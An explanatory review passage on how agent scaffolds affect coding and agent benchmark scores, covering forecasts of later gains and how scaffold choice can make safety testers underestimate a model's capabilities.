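Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, fitted a formula in which each scaffold adds a fixed number of points to each model's score. The formula matched the leaderboard with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but a close fit was nearly guaranteed because it had 16 adjustable parameters to match 20 scores.

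Their direct tests are more informative. In six of nine comparisons, the difference between two scaffolds changed significantly with the model, and in two comparisons the order reversed. Some of the variation comes from developers changing their scaffolds rather than from the model. For example, three submissions that paired the same named scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 issues.

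#### Scaffolds in late 2026

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most earlier studies lacked. On the 45 hardest issues, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same one. On a larger set, eight of 12 differences between scaffolds were smaller than five points.

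The exceptions weren't related to the models' strength. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its replies in OpenCode hit the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't let a model continue after that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard issues. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every scaffold.

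*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives some evidence that strong models depend less on the choice of scaffold. Leading systems solve about 99% of its 642 tasks, which hides most differences, but 51 harder tasks make them easier to see. Across three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of those tasks, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, and Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 to 32.

All of these studies compare one scaffold with another. Even mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and lets it act, see the result and act again. Without any scaffold, a model couldn't open the files, let alone test a repair. The small differences therefore show that a simple scaffold is often enough for repairing software, not that scaffolding adds little.

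#### Other kinds of work

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the choice of scaffold still greatly affects how well strong models score. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the scaffold, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. Across 20 models, the median gap between a model's lowest and highest scores was 13.6 points. These are public submissions, and some developers may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

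Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. GAIA is a set of research tasks for a general assistant. On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most 13 for the three leading models. The prediction failed on the harder tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 14 points, or 28 when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault.

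The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure planning alone. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the same tasks. Still, a strong model gained a lot from structure on hard tasks. Similarly, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode on ProgramBench. Strong models may not need the help on easy tasks, but they may be the only ones able to use it on hard tasks.

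### Forecasts of later gains

If a technique helps only sufficiently capable models, a null result on a weak model doesn't limit how much it will help a more capable one. A forecaster who had tried chain-of-thought prompting only on PaLM 8B would have found a slight loss and might have dropped it. The same prompt raised PaLM 62B's score by 20 points.

A null result on a strong model can instead mean that training has already taught it the technique, as with "think step by step" in reasoning models. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart by reading the model's answers without the technique. If they already contain the steps or checks that the technique asks for, the model has probably learned it in training. If the model attempts those steps or checks when given the technique but does them badly, a better model may still benefit.

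#### Sudden gains on a fixed model

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that a finished model can still improve a lot. They measured improvements as compute-equivalent gain, and most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A verifier that chose among 100 solutions improved performance on a mathematics benchmark more than a 26-fold increase would. Where a technique needed extra training, it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never train a leading model could still improve one.

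These figures came from papers that introduced successful techniques, so they are weak evidence of how well a typical idea works. They also apply to particular benchmarks, so a gain on arithmetic equivalent to five times the compute doesn't make the model better at everything.

More recent measurements still show large gains on fixed models, sometimes just from letting the model work longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In its cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI also found that the ability to use a higher limit seems to depend on the model, so allowing more time looks like another technique that helps only models that can keep making progress.

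#### Progress from better models

The other view is that new models matter more than new scaffolds. In results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4 scored 73.2% with the same scaffold. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and by 16.8 points across 12 models with one scaffold. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of a single scaffold, in which performance with a fixed model did not improve significantly and token use nearly doubled.

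Terminal-Bench allows a rough exchange rate between the two:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | – |

GPT-5.2 in the simpler scaffold scored higher than GPT-5 in the better one, and GPT-5.3-Codex in the simpler scaffold scored higher than GPT-5.2 in the better one. In this family, the better scaffold raised scores slightly less than moving to the next model did, so building scaffolds looks like a poor use of effort for someone who can wait for the next release. But testing GPT-5 only in the simpler scaffold would underestimate what it can do by 14 points, which is a large error for anyone trying to measure the current model.

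Progress from better models also overlaps with progress from better scaffolds. Developers now train models to reason, use tools and check their work, which earlier models did only when a scaffold made them, so what looks like progress in models may partly come from building old scaffolds into training. Experiments by Gai and colleagues suggest that a model often has to be larger to learn to carry out a search procedure itself, so a larger successor may achieve without a scaffold what today's model achieves with one.

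### Safety tests

Safety testers need to know whether a model can do something dangerous, so the relevant score is the best one that a determined user could get. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, under which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If some techniques help only sufficiently capable models, the size of that buffer is hard to choose. Gains measured on weaker models may underestimate the gain on the next model, which may be the first that can use a technique.

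METR, which evaluates advanced models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. According to Starace, METR treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation could make a very large difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither of these commercial products outperformed its default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That result is reassuring about the scaffolds available then, but it doesn't cover ones built later.

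Adding scaffolding can lead testers to underestimate a model. In *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol scored almost 20 points lower in OpenCode than with a plain prompt. A plain prompt, a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one can each work best, so a test that uses only one of them can miss what the model can do.

Testers can also measure the abilities that a technique needs, such as how accurately the model completes single steps or judges its own answers. Because errors compound along a chain of thought, a gradual rise in accuracy per step can turn the technique's effect from a small loss into a large gain. Testers who recorded only the final effect would think the technique useless until it suddenly worked, while those who also tracked step accuracy could see the improvement that led to the change.

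Models that anyone can download also need retesting as scaffolds improve, because their weights stay in circulation. Even if a weak model never gains from tree search or self-criticism, a stronger model released a year later can write rules and checks for it, as GPT-5.5 did for GPT-5.4-mini. Release-day test results can therefore go out of date even though the model hasn't changed.
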